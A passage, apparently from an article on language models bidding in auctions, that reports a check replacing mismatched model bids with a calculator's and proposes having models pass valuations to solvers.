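Khaleti and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's answer with the profits it wrote down while reasoning. When they didn't match, the calculator's bid replaced the model's. With the 768-token limit, this raised the recovered share to between 84% and 100%. They see a role for language models mainly where a bid depends on information a calculator can't use, such as notes from the advertiser or the goals of a brand.

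This suggests having the model read the rules, ask the owner what the goods are worth and pass the numbers to a solver. For an oil lease, the solver could be a simulation like the one Capen's group used. The simulation would condition on winning, so the model would not have to do this itself.

A model that calls a solver can still choose the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 5 mistook a second-price auction for a first-price one, so it would presumably have called a first-price solver and received the same bad bid. Khaleti and colleagues did not test models that call a tool. A designer can check for this mistake by describing the same auction in several ways and seeing whether the model calls the same solver with the same numbers each time.
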